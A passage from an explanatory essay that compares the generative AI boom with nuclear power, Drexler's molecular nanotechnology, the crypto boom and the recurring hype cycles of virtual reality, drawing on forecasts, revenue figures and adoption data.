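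Technology companies now want nuclear electricity for the data centres that train and run AI. Liu and colleagues list Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the investors. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy the output of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner closed in 2019 and plans to restart. In January 2026 Meta announced agreements with three companies for up to 6.6 gigawatts by 2035, some from existing plants and some from designs that nobody has yet run commercially.

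These deals show that some buyers will pay well for steady, low-carbon power. They are only weak evidence that reactors are getting cheaper, since reopening an old plant avoids most of the cost of building a new one. The World Nuclear Association, an industry group, says capacity could reach 1,457 gigawatts by 2050, more than three times today's. Vogtle and Flamanville are reasons to give that forecast the scrutiny Koomey and Hultman recommended.

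### Drexler's assemblers

Molecular nanotechnology is the proposal that K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, popularised in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out in technical detail in *Nanosystems* (1992). Ordinary chemists mix huge numbers of molecules and let them collide at random until some react. Drexler wanted machines to choose where each reaction happens. He proposed roughly the following steps:

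1. A tiny arm, built from molecules, picks up a small and highly reactive molecule.
2. The arm carries it to an exact spot on the object under construction, keeping it away from everything else it might react with.
3. It presses the molecule into place, so that a chemical bond forms at that spot.
4. The arm returns for another molecule and repeats the cycle under the control of a program.
5. Some of these machines, which Drexler called assemblers, build more assemblers.
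6. Vast numbers of them then work together to make objects large enough to use.

In a 1959 lecture, the physicist Richard Feynman suggested arranging atoms one by one, and two IBM researchers, Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer, did so in 1989. They used a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument with an extremely fine tip, to move 35 xenon atoms into the letters "IBM". *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* recounts that this took 22 hours at four degrees above absolute zero, or about 38 minutes per atom. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so one microscope working at that speed would need more than a billion billion years to place them.

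The fifth step matters because machines that copy themselves could make atom-by-atom manufacturing practical. In an example from *Engines of Creation*, a machine copies itself in 1,000 seconds, and each copy does the same. After ten hours and 36 doublings, there are about 69 billion machines. Copying on that scale also suggested a disaster. Drexler described replicators that escape, feed on living things and multiply until they have consumed the natural world, which people came to call "grey goo". In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular factories would not need free-roaming replicators, since the machinery could stay fixed in place and depend on outside supplies.

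### Smalley's objections

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a ball-shaped carbon molecule, raised two objections to the proposal in *Scientific American* in 2001.

He called one problem "fat fingers". He argued that controlling a chemical reaction means controlling every atom near it, perhaps a dozen or more, and that each would need its own manipulator. Because the manipulators would also be made of atoms, they could not all fit in a space about a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) across. He called the other problem "sticky fingers". An atom held by a manipulator would tend to bond to it, so the manipulator could not release the atom in the right place.

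Drexler and several colleagues replied that year, and Drexler and Smalley continued the argument in letters that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in December 2003. Drexler said Smalley had refuted a machine nobody had proposed. He said an assembler would hold a reactive molecule by one end, rather than hold each atom separately, and bring the other end into contact with the target, where ordinary chemical forces would complete the reaction. As evidence that molecular machines can build precisely, he pointed to the ribosome, which assembles proteins in living cells from genetic instructions.

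Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, so they cannot make things like steel or silicon chips, which water would spoil. He asked what chemistry assemblers would use if they worked without water. Drexler said they would use neither ribosomes nor water. Instead, conveyors and positioning devices would bring reactive molecules together, as he had described in *Nanosystems*. Smalley was unconvinced and accused Drexler of frightening children with stories about self-replicating robots.

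Drexler had the stronger argument on "fat fingers" because his design did not need a finger for every atom. He also had some experimental support, since in 1999 Hyojune Lee and Wilson Ho at Cornell University had used a microscope tip to bond a carbon monoxide molecule to a single iron atom. But making one bond this way is far from building a machine that makes billions of correct bonds in sequence, including those in its own parts. Drexler had calculations for such a machine but no working example, and Smalley's question about which reactions it would use still needed an experimental answer.

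### Where the money went

When President Clinton launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, he quoted Feynman's question about arranging atoms one by one and proposed about $500 million in initial funding. The programme defined nanotechnology mainly by size, as work on things roughly 1 to 100 nanometres across. That definition covered much of existing chemistry, materials science and electronics, and those fields received most of the money. The vision of tiny machines that build things helped win public support, but Drexler's line of research got almost nothing.

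In 2003 Congress asked for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The National Research Council, an advisory body of the US national academies, published its findings in 2006 in *A Matter of Size*. The committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions Drexler's machines could carry out, how fast they would run, how many errors they would make or how efficient they would be, though it did not call them impossible. It recommended funding experiments to test the idea, but no large programme followed.

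Lack of public money is therefore part of the explanation, and so few people tried the idea that we cannot say with confidence that it failed on its merits. Private investors could have funded it, though, and one did. Jim Von Ehr, a software entrepreneur, founded Zyvex in 1997 to build an assembler, but the company ended up selling microscope tools and materials strengthened with carbon nanotubes. A partly working assembler would earn little, whereas better materials can earn money at each stage of development.

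In 2001 the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of basic research, published a forecast that the market for nanotechnology as a whole would reach a trillion dollars by 2015, and the US standards agency later repeated the figure. *What's Behind Technological Hype?*, a 2019 article by the technology analyst Jeffrey Funk in Issues in Science and Technology, reported that sales of graphene and carbon nanotubes, the most heavily promoted nanomaterials, were still far below $5 billion. Yet the consultancy Lux Research put revenue from "nano-enabled" products above $1 trillion in 2013, two years ahead of the forecast. That total counts the full price of each finished product, so it is a poor measure of how much nanotechnology added.

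The useful nanotechnology products, which sell under other names, came from chemistry rather than from machines that put atoms in chosen places. Chemists make quantum dots by controlling the temperature and ingredients of a solution so that crystals grow to the right size, which sets their colour. The fatty particles in Covid-19 vaccines assemble themselves when manufacturers mix the ingredients under the right conditions.

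US federal spending through the initiative had passed $40 billion by 2023, and *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* gives a little over $45 billion as the highest estimate of the total. Spread over a quarter of a century, this was enough to support useful research, but too little to cause a financial crash when the promised assemblers were not built.

Researchers can now place atoms much better than IBM could in 1989, but only in small numbers and for special purposes. In December 2025 the Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing reported a quantum processor with eleven qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, built around a handful of phosphorus atoms in silicon. Its engineers use a microscope tip to remove hydrogen from chosen spots on a silicon surface, and phosphorus from a gas then attaches at those spots through ordinary chemical reactions. As of late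 2026 nobody has demonstrated an assembler that can make a wide range of products or copy itself.

AI would fall short as nuclear power did if its systems could do the work they were built for, but the cost of running them, checking their output and meeting safety rules kept them out of most of the economy. It would fall short as molecular nanotechnology did if nobody ever built the general, self-improving machine that its promoters and critics describe, and the funding and the name "AI" went to narrower but useful software.

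## How does the crypto boom compare with the generative AI boom?

Cryptocurrency, which some critics compare with AI, is a closer match than nuclear reactors or Drexler's assemblers. The two booms came within a few years of each other, and many of the same investors promoted both. The deadlines for several of crypto's promises have also passed.

### What a blockchain does

A blockchain is a record of transactions, grouped into blocks, that many computers hold in identical copies. Each block contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so anyone who changed an old entry would have to redo every later block. Bitcoin, launched in 2009, added a way for strangers to agree on the next block without a bank. Computers called miners compete to solve a puzzle that takes a great deal of computing, and the winner adds the block and collects new coins. Ethereum, a blockchain launched in 2015, popularised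 smart contracts, which are programs that move money when set conditions hold. Non-fungible tokens (NFTs) are unique entries that record who owns something, such as a digital picture. Stablecoins are tokens whose issuers promise to exchange them for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar.

### The promises that came due

Bitcoin works as the electronic cash that its founding paper promised, but it handles only about seven payments a second worldwide. Users bid for the limited space in each block, and the average fee passed $50 at busy times in 2017 and 2021. El Salvador made Bitcoin legal tender in 2021, then in January 2025 dropped the rule that businesses must accept it. A Federal Reserve survey found that about 8% of US adults held or used cryptocurrency in 2024, and about 2% used it to buy something or send money.

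The most widely repeated forecast came from the World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015), a survey of 816 technology executives and experts. Of the respondents, 57.9% expected 10% of the world's gross domestic product (GDP) to be on blockchains by 2025. The forecast is hard to score, because GDP is the value produced in a year and the value of tokens is a stock of wealth. If the value of all crypto-assets counts, the target was about $12 trillion. The market fell far short of that, peaking at a little over $4 trillion in October 2025 and dropping to $1.92 trillion by 4 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Falls 10% as Crypto Derivatives Losses Reach About $2 Billion* (2026).

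The same survey shows that an easy prediction can come true without changing much. Some 73.1% of respondents expected a government to collect tax through a blockchain by 2025, and the Swiss canton of Zug began accepting tax payments in Bitcoin and Ether, Ethereum's currency, in 2021. But the respondents were also wrong about other technologies. Most expected that by 2025 driverless cars would make up 10% of cars on American roads and 3D printers would make 5% of consumer products. Three-quarters expected AI to perform 30% of corporate audits. The respondents worked in the industry, so their errors are a reason to discount insiders' predictions of when any technology, including AI, will reach a milestone. The survey's method also favoured early dates, because the World Economic Forum left out everyone who answered "never" when it calculated the average year for each event.

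In July 2019 Gartner (2019) projected that blockchain would add slightly more than $176 billion of business value by 2025 and over $3.1 trillion by 2030. In October it repeated the 2030 figure but put half of it in 2025, almost nine times its July figure for that year. There is no standard measure of "business value", so the smaller forecast is hard to check, and it is too early to judge the 2030 one. The best-known corporate projects went badly. IBM and the shipping company Maersk closed TradeLens, their blockchain for tracking cargo, after announcing in 2022 that it had not become commercially viable. The same year the Australian stock exchange abandoned a blockchain system for settling trades and wrote off about A$250 million. Gartner (2022) reported that, on average from 2016 to 2021, 45% of chief information officers said their organisation had no interest in blockchain.

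"Web3" was the slogan of the 2021 crypto boom. Its promoters said people would own the online services they used by holding tokens in them, and these services would displace companies such as Google and Facebook. Few promoters said when this would happen, and the largest online services still belong to ordinary companies.

### The 43 projects

Blockchain's promoters also promised to help poor countries, where a shared record that nobody can secretly alter might reduce corruption or prove who owns a piece of land. In 2018 John Burg, Christine Murphy and Jean Paul Pétraud, who evaluate development programmes, searched the internet for such projects and documented 43. Crowdfund Insider's *USAID* quotes the claims they found, including one that operating costs had fallen by up to 90%. *Blockchain Use Case Failure* (Vota, 2018) reports that they found no documented results for any of the claims,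 and no practical lessons. They then contacted several blockchain companies, none of which would share data on results.

Vota's headline announced "zero impact found", and Burg objected in the comments that people had distorted the message. He and his colleagues had wanted to show how to fill gaps in knowledge when designing a project, not to debunk anything. A missing evaluation does not prove that a project failed, and many of the projects were new. But the search favoured the most publicised projects, and a company that had cut costs by 90% would have had good reason to publish the figures. The review is therefore good evidence that the publicity went beyond the results, but weaker evidence that the projects did nothing.

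Other work from the period suggests why results were scarce. FinDev Gateway's *Closing the “Blockchain for Development” Evidence Gap* (2018) reports that guides for choosing between a blockchain and a centralised database usually recommend the database, which is simpler. A blockchain is useful when several parties must share a record and none trusts the others to keep it. Vota cites the writer David Gerard's finding that a much-publicised World Food Programme blockchain had only one organisation on it, so it was just a set of duplicate databases. Pisa and Juden, in *Blockchain and Economic Development*, argue that the main obstacles often lie outside the technology. For example, a blockchain that preserves a land register cannot settle which of two families owns a field. The German development agency GIZ found success in a few simple uses, such as sending money across borders and proving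 when a document existed.

### What did grow

Speculation grew more than crypto's other uses. Bitcoin reached a record of more than $126,000 in October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026). On 4 December 2026 it fell to $50,330, about 60% below the record. BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin slides towards US$50,000 as AI threat to encryption sends investors* (2026) attributes the latest fall to fears that advances in AI could help break the encryption that protects crypto-assets. Gartner valued the whole crypto market at about $2 trillion in March 2022, and it has not grown in the almost five years since.

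Stablecoins are the strongest evidence that crypto is useful, since nobody buys a token fixed at one dollar hoping its price will rise. CoinLab's *Stablecoin supply is down $20.8B in 2026, first annual drop since 2023* (2026) reports that the supply of dollar stablecoins grew by $72.5 billion in 2024 and $100.1 billion in 2025, to $303.0 billion. In July 2025 the United States passed the GENIUS Act, its first federal law on stablecoins. It requires issuers to back each token with cash or safe short-term assets such as Treasury bills and to publish their reserves monthly, and it bars them from paying interest to holders. The law takes effect by January 2027.

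Payments explain only part of this growth. Traders also hold stablecoins between purchases of other tokens, and supply shrank to $282.2 billion by 26 November 2026 as the wider market fell. The consultancy McKinsey and the data company Artemis estimated that people and businesses made about $390 billion of real payments in stablecoins in 2025, roughly 1% of the total stablecoin volume on blockchains. Stablecoins do work as a payment business, but a tiny one compared with the world's banks and card networks.

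### The two booms side by side

Generative AI has gained users faster than crypto did. Its boom began with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and four years later ChatGPT alone has more than 1.2 billion weekly users. Bitcoin is much older, but the general public first bought cryptocurrency in large numbers in 2017. The trading platform Crypto.com estimated that about 300 million people owned some at the end of 2021, four years later. Dating the AI boom from the 2017 technical advances that ChatGPT relies on would not reverse the result, since crypto has fewer users today than ChatGPT does.

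The table gives the most recent figures available for each measure. Companies with a stake in the outcome supplied most of the user numbers.

| | Crypto | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Users** | About 716 million owners and 40–70 million monthly users (2025); 64 million active stablecoin addresses a month (November 2026) | ChatGPT: 400 million a week (early 2025), more than 1.2 billion (December 2026) |
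| **Main uses** | Holding and trading for profit; some payments | Advice, finding information, writing, programming |
| **Revenue from customers** | Coinbase, the largest US exchange: about $7 billion (2025) | OpenAI: about $13 billion (2025), then about $2 billion a month (March 2026) |
| **Money from investors** | About $20 billion of venture capital (2025), besides purchases of tokens | OpenAI alone: about $40 billion (2025) and a $122 billion round (March 2026) |
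| **Tradable token** | Central to most projects | None needed |
| **Electricity** | Bitcoin: about 138 terawatt-hours a year (2025 estimate) | A growing minority of the 415 terawatt-hours that all data centres used (2024) |
| **Fraud losses reported to the FBI** | About $11 billion (2025) | About $0.9 billion (2025) |

The gap in users is wider when measured by how often people use each technology. The 2025 estimates of crypto owners and users come from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm and large investor in crypto. By its figures, fewer than one owner in ten makes a transaction in a given month. The November 2026 count comes from EconoTimes' *Aptos Leads Weekly Chain Gains as Stablecoin Capitalization Reaches $283.62 Billion* (2026). It covers addresses, which are like account numbers, so one person may be counted several times, while an exchange may serve thousands of people from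 one address.

ChatGPT's users return often. OpenAI counted about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, roughly 26 per weekly user. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with an OpenAI product manager, reports that people now make about a fifth as many search-like requests to ChatGPT as to Google, and that 250 million people a week use ChatGPT's voice features. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese report relaying Bloomberg, puts the number of paying users above 100 million. In February 2026 OpenAI had counted just over 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million business users.

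The two industries earn money from different activities. Coinbase earns most of its income from fees on trades and from its share of the interest on stablecoin reserves. When Bitcoin lost about three-quarters of its value between late 2021 and late 2022, Coinbase's annual revenue fell from $7.8 billion to $3.2 billion. OpenAI's customers pay for answers, text and code, and the company's revenue doesn't depend directly on any asset's price.

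Generative AI depends more on investors than crypto does, at least in dollars. The Centre for Future Generations noted in 2025 that OpenAI spent more cash than it took in and that by some estimates it might not have positive cash flow until 2029. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent about $400 billion on data centres and other equipment in 2025, and early in 2026 they planned to spend about $650 billion that year. Not all of this spending is for AI, but the total far exceeds what customers pay AI developers. This gap supports the doubts Jim Covello of Goldman Sachs has raised about returns.

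Crypto tokens give their holders a reason to promote the technology, because the price rises when more people buy, whereas a ChatGPT subscriber gains nothing if other people subscribe. Tokens also make user counts harder to interpret, since many "users" are investors hoping to sell at a profit.

The two industries also use electricity for different reasons. Bitcoin miners spend roughly as much on electricity as the coins they can win are worth, so consumption follows the price of Bitcoin, and a block containing one payment would take about as much electricity as a full one. AI's consumption rises with use and with the training of new models. Ethereum cut its electricity use by more than 99% in 2022 by replacing mining with a system in which participants put up deposits, so heavy consumption is a design choice for blockchains.

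Fraud was central to crypto's crash. In May 2022 the stablecoin TerraUSD collapsed, and in November the exchange FTX failed after its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had secretly spent billions of dollars of customers' money. Criminals use crypto partly because no bank can reverse the payments. The FBI's figure for AI covers crimes in which criminals used AI, such as faking a relative's voice, so it mostly measures how useful the technology is to criminals. Neither that figure nor the one for crypto measures how much companies lied to their investors.

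### The same promoters and the same labels

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2014 that Bitcoin resembled personal computers in 1975 and the internet in 1993. In 2023 he published the essay "Why AI Will Save the World". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also co-founded Worldcoin, which scans people's eyes and gives them crypto tokens. FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic, which makes Claude.

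Companies changed their names too. In December 2017 the drinks company Long Island Iced Tea renamed itself Long Blockchain, and its share price nearly tripled in a day. It never built a significant blockchain business, and US regulators later revoked the registration of its shares. Applied Blockchain became Applied Digital in 2022 and now builds data centres for AI. The software company C3 has been called C3 Energy, then C3 IoT (for "internet of things"), then C3.ai.

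Some companies' claims about using AI are false. The Centre for Future Generations says "AI washing", or exaggerating a product's use of AI, is widespread. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for it. In 2025 American prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $40 million, with fraud. They allege that workers in the Philippines made the purchases the founder said AI was making.

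All this is evidence about promoters. It is evidence about the technology only if promoters back successes and disappointments at different rates. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that one heralded technology in ten transforms society, and that an investor backs 90% of those that will and 60% of those that won't. The investor's support then raises the odds that a technology will transform society from 1 to 9 to 1.5 to 9, or from a probability of 10% to about 14%. If the investor backs both kinds equally often, the probability stays at 10%. Their support counts against AI only if they back disappointments more often than successes.

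Some crypto investors may be able to profit even from projects that fail. A fund that buys tokens cheaply can often sell them to the public within a year or two, before anyone knows whether the project works. Investors in an AI company usually have to wait for a sale or a stock-market listing. Marc Andreessen's record includes the internet as well as crypto, since he helped write Mosaic, the web browser that made the internet popular. Not everyone who is enthusiastic about AI was enthusiastic about crypto. Bill Gates said in 2022 that crypto relied on finding a "greater fool" to sell to, and in 2023 he called AI as fundamental as the personal computer.

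Renaming is a similarly poor guide to whether a technology will succeed, because companies adopt fashionable names to attract investors whether or not the technology works. Many added ".com" to their names in the late 1990s, and the internet still succeeded. CoreWeave began in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto, which mined Ether, then changed its name and business. In 2025 it had about $5 billion in revenue from renting out computing power, mostly to AI companies. The fraudulent crypto exchange FTX also made a sound investment in Anthropic, and its stake later brought in about $1.3 billion for its creditors.

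### Use without speculation

The argument against comparing the two booms is that people use generative AI without hoping to resell it, and that many pay for it. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, and the analyst Jeffrey Funk proposed a similar test in *Blinded by the Hype*, published in June 2022, before ChatGPT existed. They argued that if a technology were useful, people would buy it. They put the market for AI at $17 billion and for blockchain at $1.9 billion, compared with $282 billion for internet software in 2000, and grouped AI with NFTs and the metaverse as hype.

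AI has since done much better on Vinsel and Funk's test. OpenAI was earning $2 billion a month in March 2026, or $24 billion a year, and in April Anthropic reported revenue at an annual rate of more than $30 billion. Together, the two companies were earning three times what Vinsel and Funk counted for the whole AI market, though only about a fifth of their figure for internet software in 2000. Their method was reasonable, but they applied it before AI's main product had gone on sale.

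Revenue can still overstate demand. Most of ChatGPT's users pay nothing, and investors cover the cost of serving them, much as they once subsidized Uber rides. Some of the AI developers' customers are start-ups spending investors' money. If prices rose to cover costs, use would fall by an unknown amount. But the number of paying users grew by more than half between February and December 2026, which is hard to attribute to free access.

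A fall in asset prices offers another test, because speculative use should shrink with them. Coinbase's revenue and the supply of stablecoins both shrank when crypto prices fell. AI has had only brief shocks of this kind. In January 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. ChatGPT still grew from about 300 million weekly users in December 2024 to 400 million in February 2025. But a one-day fall in one company's share price is a mild test, and a long slump in AI investment could force developers to charge more or offer less.

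Gerard, who has written about crypto's failures for years, suggests looking for uses in production that would have been impossible without the technology. Crypto has some narrow ones, such as holding dollars in a country whose banks restrict them. Generative AI has far more, since hundreds of millions of people now use it for help with writing, study or programming that no earlier software could give. Gerard also objects to defending Bitcoin by comparing it with the early internet, because most new technologies fail and a slump doesn't mean a recovery will follow. The same objection applies when AI's promoters answer doubts about profits by pointing out that Amazon survived the dot-com crash.

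## Why has virtual reality been hyped and dropped more than once?

Virtual reality (VR) has twice recovered from a slump but still has not met its promoters' promises. A VR headset puts a screen and a lens in front of each eye. Sensors track the wearer's head, and a computer redraws the picture as the head turns, so the wearer seems to be inside a computer-generated place. The computer scientist Ivan Sutherland built a headset of this kind in 1968 and hung it from the ceiling, partly because it was heavy.

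### Gloves, arcades and the Virtual Boy

Jaron Lanier, an American programmer, popularised the term "virtual reality" in the late 1980s. His company, VPL Research, sold a headset called the EyePhone for nearly $10,000, and the computers that drew its pictures cost far more. Lanier hoped people would practise what he called "post-symbolic communication", building shared worlds to show one another what they meant instead of describing it in words. VPL's customers were mostly laboratories and large companies. VPL ran out of money in the early 1990s, and Sun Microsystems later bought its patents.

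Starting in 1991, the British company Virtuality put headsets in arcades, where players paid a few dollars for a few minutes in a blocky shooting game. Each machine cost tens of thousands of dollars, and the company became insolvent in 1997. Sega showed a $200 home headset in 1993 and cancelled it the next year. Sega said the effect was so realistic that players might hurt themselves moving about, but testers had reported headaches and motion sickness.

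Nintendo released the $180 Virtual Boy in 1995. It was VR mainly in name, since it stood on a table, did not track the player's head movements and showed pictures only in red and black. Nintendo dropped it within a year, after selling about 770,000 worldwide. By then, investors and journalists were excited about the World Wide Web instead.

### Oculus and the return of the headset

Smartphones revived VR by making small, sharp screens and motion sensors cheap. Palmer Luckey, a hobbyist in California, combined these parts with inexpensive lenses that gave a wide view. The lenses distorted the picture, so software first distorted it the opposite way to compensate. In 2012 his company, Oculus, asked the public for $250,000 on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and raised $2.4 million. Facebook bought Oculus two years later for about $2 billion.

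Oculus, HTC and Sony all released headsets in 2016, at prices from $399 to $799. The Oculus and HTC headsets also had to be wired to a powerful gaming computer. Google and Samsung sold cheap holders that turned a phone into a headset, but few people kept using them, and both companies gave up on them within about four years. Sony's was the best-selling of the full-priced headsets, with sales passing five million in about three years. Those sales were respectable for a gaming accessory, but Facebook had bought Oculus expecting billions of people to use virtual reality.

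### The metaverse

The third boom began during the Covid-19 pandemic. Facebook's Quest 2 headset, released in October 2020 for $299, did not need a computer or phone, and people stuck at home bought millions of them. In October 2021 Facebook renamed itself Meta, after the "metaverse", a shared virtual world where people would work, shop and socialise. Mark Zuckerberg wrote that he hoped the metaverse would reach a billion people within a decade and host hundreds of billions of dollars of commerce.

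In 2022 the bank Citi estimated that the metaverse economy could be worth $8 trillion to $13 trillion by 2030, and McKinsey estimated up to $5 trillion. These forecasts cannot be checked until 2030. Meta's virtual world, Horizon Worlds, had fewer than 200,000 monthly users that autumn, according to company documents obtained by *The Wall Street Journal*. Meta's original target was 500,000 by the end of the year. Lockdowns had ended, and ChatGPT's release that November gave investors another technology to back.

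Apple joined late, announcing the Vision Pro in 2023 and releasing it in February 2024 for $3,499. Velasco (2026) reports in *Apple's Next Vision Pro On 'Life Support' As Meta Raises The Stakes* that the headset has not become popular and that Apple's attempts to revive the product line have failed. In August 2026 Apple cut about 100 jobs from the Vision Pro group, according to PYMNTS's *Apple Cuts Vision Pro Roles to Focus on Smart Glasses Push* (2026).

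### Forecasts against sales

The target dates of many forecasts from these booms have now passed. Some of the forecasts cover VR together with augmented reality (AR), in which a device adds images to the wearer's view of the real surroundings.

| What the forecaster predicted | Date of forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US sales of the Virtual Boy by the end of 1995 | 1995 | 1.5 million | About 350,000 shipped by December |
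| Spending on AR and VR in 2020 | August 2016 | More than $162 billion | About $12 billion |
| AR and VR headsets shipped in 2025 | January 2016 | 125 million | About 7 million |
| Growth in headset shipments in 2024 | March 2024 | 44% | 10% |
| Share of people spending an hour a day in the metaverse by 2026 | February 2022 | 25% | A few per cent at most |

The $162 billion forecast comes from *Worldwide Revenues for Augmented and Virtual Reality Forecast to Reach $162 Billion* (2016), a press release from IDC, a large market-research firm. Actual spending was about 7% of that, based on the figure in IDC's *Worldwide Spending on Augmented and Virtual Reality Forecast to Deliver Strong Growth* (2020). The pandemic does not explain the miss, because spending had reached only $7.9 billion in 2019.

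IDC repeatedly predicted that the market would grow rapidly within a few years. TelecomTV's *Pandemic Tempers Growth in AR/VR Spending, but the Long-Term Outlook is Positive* (2020) reports IDC's July 2020 forecast of $136.9 billion in AR/VR spending for 2024. By November, IDC had cut that forecast to $72.8 billion. IDC (2022) put spending in 2022 at $13.8 billion and forecast $50.9 billion for 2026.

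Goldman Sachs's base case included the 125 million headsets, along with $45 billion of hardware sales and $35 billion of software sales in 2025. TechChannel News' *XR headwear shipments to dip 12% in 2026* cites a forecast by the research firm Omdia that shipments of headsets and display glasses will fall 12% to 6.2 million in 2026, which implies about 7 million in 2025. Even Goldman's pessimistic case, $15 billion of hardware sales, would have required those 7 million devices to sell for more than $2,100 each on average, while most Quest headsets cost $300 to $500.

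Goldman's analysts thought their forecast was cautious because it assumed far slower adoption than smartphones or tablets had seen. But both of those products were runaway successes, so a forecast of slower growth could still be much too high. Deloitte's forecast the same year was closer. It called VR a "billion dollar niche", expected sales of about 2.5 million headsets in 2016 and thought keen gamers would buy most of them. Sony had sold 915,000 headsets by February 2017, more than Oculus or HTC, so Deloitte's figure was, if anything, a little high for full-priced models.

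Gartner's metaverse forecast is harder to score. Gartner (2022) predicted that a quarter of all people, or about two billion, would spend at least an hour a day in the metaverse by 2026. Its definition covered any type of device, as Campus Technology's *By 2026, 1 in 4 People Will Spend at Least 1 Hour* (2022) notes, so counting only headset users would be unfair. Roblox, one of the largest online game worlds, had about 150 million daily users in late 2025, or under 2% of the world's people. The forecast might hold if every online game and video call counted, but Gartner also expected separate activities to move into a single environment, and they haven't.

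### Headsets and Meta in 2026

Headset shipments peaked at 11.2 million in 2021, according to IDC, when smartphone makers were shipping well over a billion phones a year. IDC (2025) expected shipments to grow 87% in 2026 and pass that peak. IDC's *Augmented and Virtual Reality Headsets Market Insights* (2026) now forecasts growth of 9.5% for the year, and even that depends on display glasses, which work mostly as wearable screens for a phone or computer. Counterpoint Research's *Global XR (AR & VR Headsets) Market Share* (2026) reports that shipments of VR headsets alone fell 18% in the second quarter of 2026 from a year earlier.

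Meta has spent and lost the most money. Its Reality Labs division had revenue of $443 million and an operating loss of $4.13 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026) attributes a 6% fall in revenue to weaker Quest sales. TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026) put the division's total losses near $88 billion in July, and the latest quarter took them past $90 billion. That is about twice what the US government has spent on its nanotechnology initiative in 25 years. Reality Labs also develops smart glasses, and Meta does not publish VR's share of the losses.

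In January 2026 Meta cut about 1,500 jobs, a tenth of its Reality Labs division, and dropped Horizon Workrooms, its virtual office, according to Auganix's *Meta Reportedly Cuts 1,500 Reality Labs Staff*. It also closed three game studios. Road to VR's *Meta Reportedly Closes Three First-party Studios* (2026) reports that Meta had by then closed five of the nine VR studios it had bought since 2019. One of them, Twisted Pixel, had released *Deadpool VR* barely two months earlier. Zuckerberg told investors in October that Meta would release new VR devices only after "major breakthroughs" and would slow its VR spending to put AI first.

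Meta and its rivals have turned to smart glasses. The most popular kind has a camera, speakers and an AI assistant but no display, and Meta sells a new line starting at $299 (Meta, 2026). Companies shipped about 2.25 million pairs without displays in the first quarter of 2026, up 167% from a year earlier, according to *Smart Glasses Surge* (Ubrani, 2026).

Analysts often count these glasses with headsets as "extended reality", or XR. ICT Business' *XR Market Grew 44.4 Percent in 2025* reports growth for the category in a year when shipments of Quest headsets fell 42.3%. But glasses without a display cannot show a virtual world, so their success does not fulfil the promises Lanier and Zuckerberg made for VR. Counting it as a success for VR would repeat what nanotechnology's promoters did when they redefined their field to include computer chips.

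### Was the hardware too early?

VR's defenders usually say that the idea was right but the hardware wasn't ready. They have a good case for the 1990s, because computers then drew crude scenes slowly, and annual sales grew enormously once phone parts became cheap. But inadequate hardware explains some of VR's obstacles better than others.

Better headsets have reduced nausea but not eliminated it. Wearers can feel sick when the picture lags behind a turning head. That delay could reach a tenth of a second or more in early systems, and good modern headsets have cut it to about a fiftieth. But players can also feel sick when they push a thumbstick to walk through a virtual room, because their eyes register movement that their inner ears do not. A faster chip cannot fix this, because delay is not the cause. Game designers get around it by letting players jump from spot to spot or stand in one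 place, which limits the kinds of games they can make.

**Weight** is coming down, but the lighter hardware is expensive. A Quest 3 weighs about half a kilogram, and a Vision Pro weighs at least 600 grams even without its battery, which connects by cable. The Meta VR Glasses, due in spring 2027, weigh about 100 grams because the computer sits in a separate box. Output Lag puts their price at $1,299.99.

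VR headsets isolate their wearers almost as much as they used to. Cameras now let wearers see the room, which stops them from walking into furniture. But a headset still covers the face, and two people on a sofa need one each to watch the same film. Some isolation is unavoidable because VR works by replacing the wearer's surroundings.

**Few activities require a headset**, and this has little to do with hardware. People can already meet, shop and chat on a laptop or phone while watching a child or a saucepan. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2022 that more than half of Quest headsets were out of use six months after purchase.

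Sales since 2021 are a rough test of the "too early" argument. In October 2024 Meta released the Quest 3S, which had a faster processor than the Quest 2 and the same launch price of $299. If customers had only been waiting for better hardware, sales should have risen in 2025, but they fell sharply. IDC attributes part of that fall to supply problems, Counterpoint Research attributes part of the 2026 fall to price rises, and lockdowns had inflated the 2021 peak. Even so, sales did not recover over four years of better headsets.

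As with Amara's law, promoters can always ask for more time, so a fair test needs a result predicted in advance. If weight was the main obstacle, headsets as light as Meta's new glasses should sell more than 11.2 million units a year once they cost a few hundred dollars.

### What a second and third wave can show

Writing off VR headsets in 1996 would have been a mistake, since the industry shipped over fourteen times as many in 2021 alone as Nintendo sold Virtual Boys. But the recovery has not so far made headsets as common as phones. Electric cars had a similar early boom around 1900 and then lost to petrol cars, but they now make up about a quarter of new cars sold worldwide. Their main early weakness was the battery, which has since improved. VR hardware improved too, but some of the reasons people stopped using their headsets remained.

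An earlier bust is therefore useful evidence only if a forecaster knows what caused it and whether that cause still exists. The same applies to AI, which has had its own slumps.

### Uses that lasted

Games are VR's largest consumer use. *Beat Saber*, in which players slash at blocks in time to music, suits the headset well because players never have to walk anywhere. It had earned more than $250 million by 2022, and its studio is one of the four that Meta bought and has kept open.

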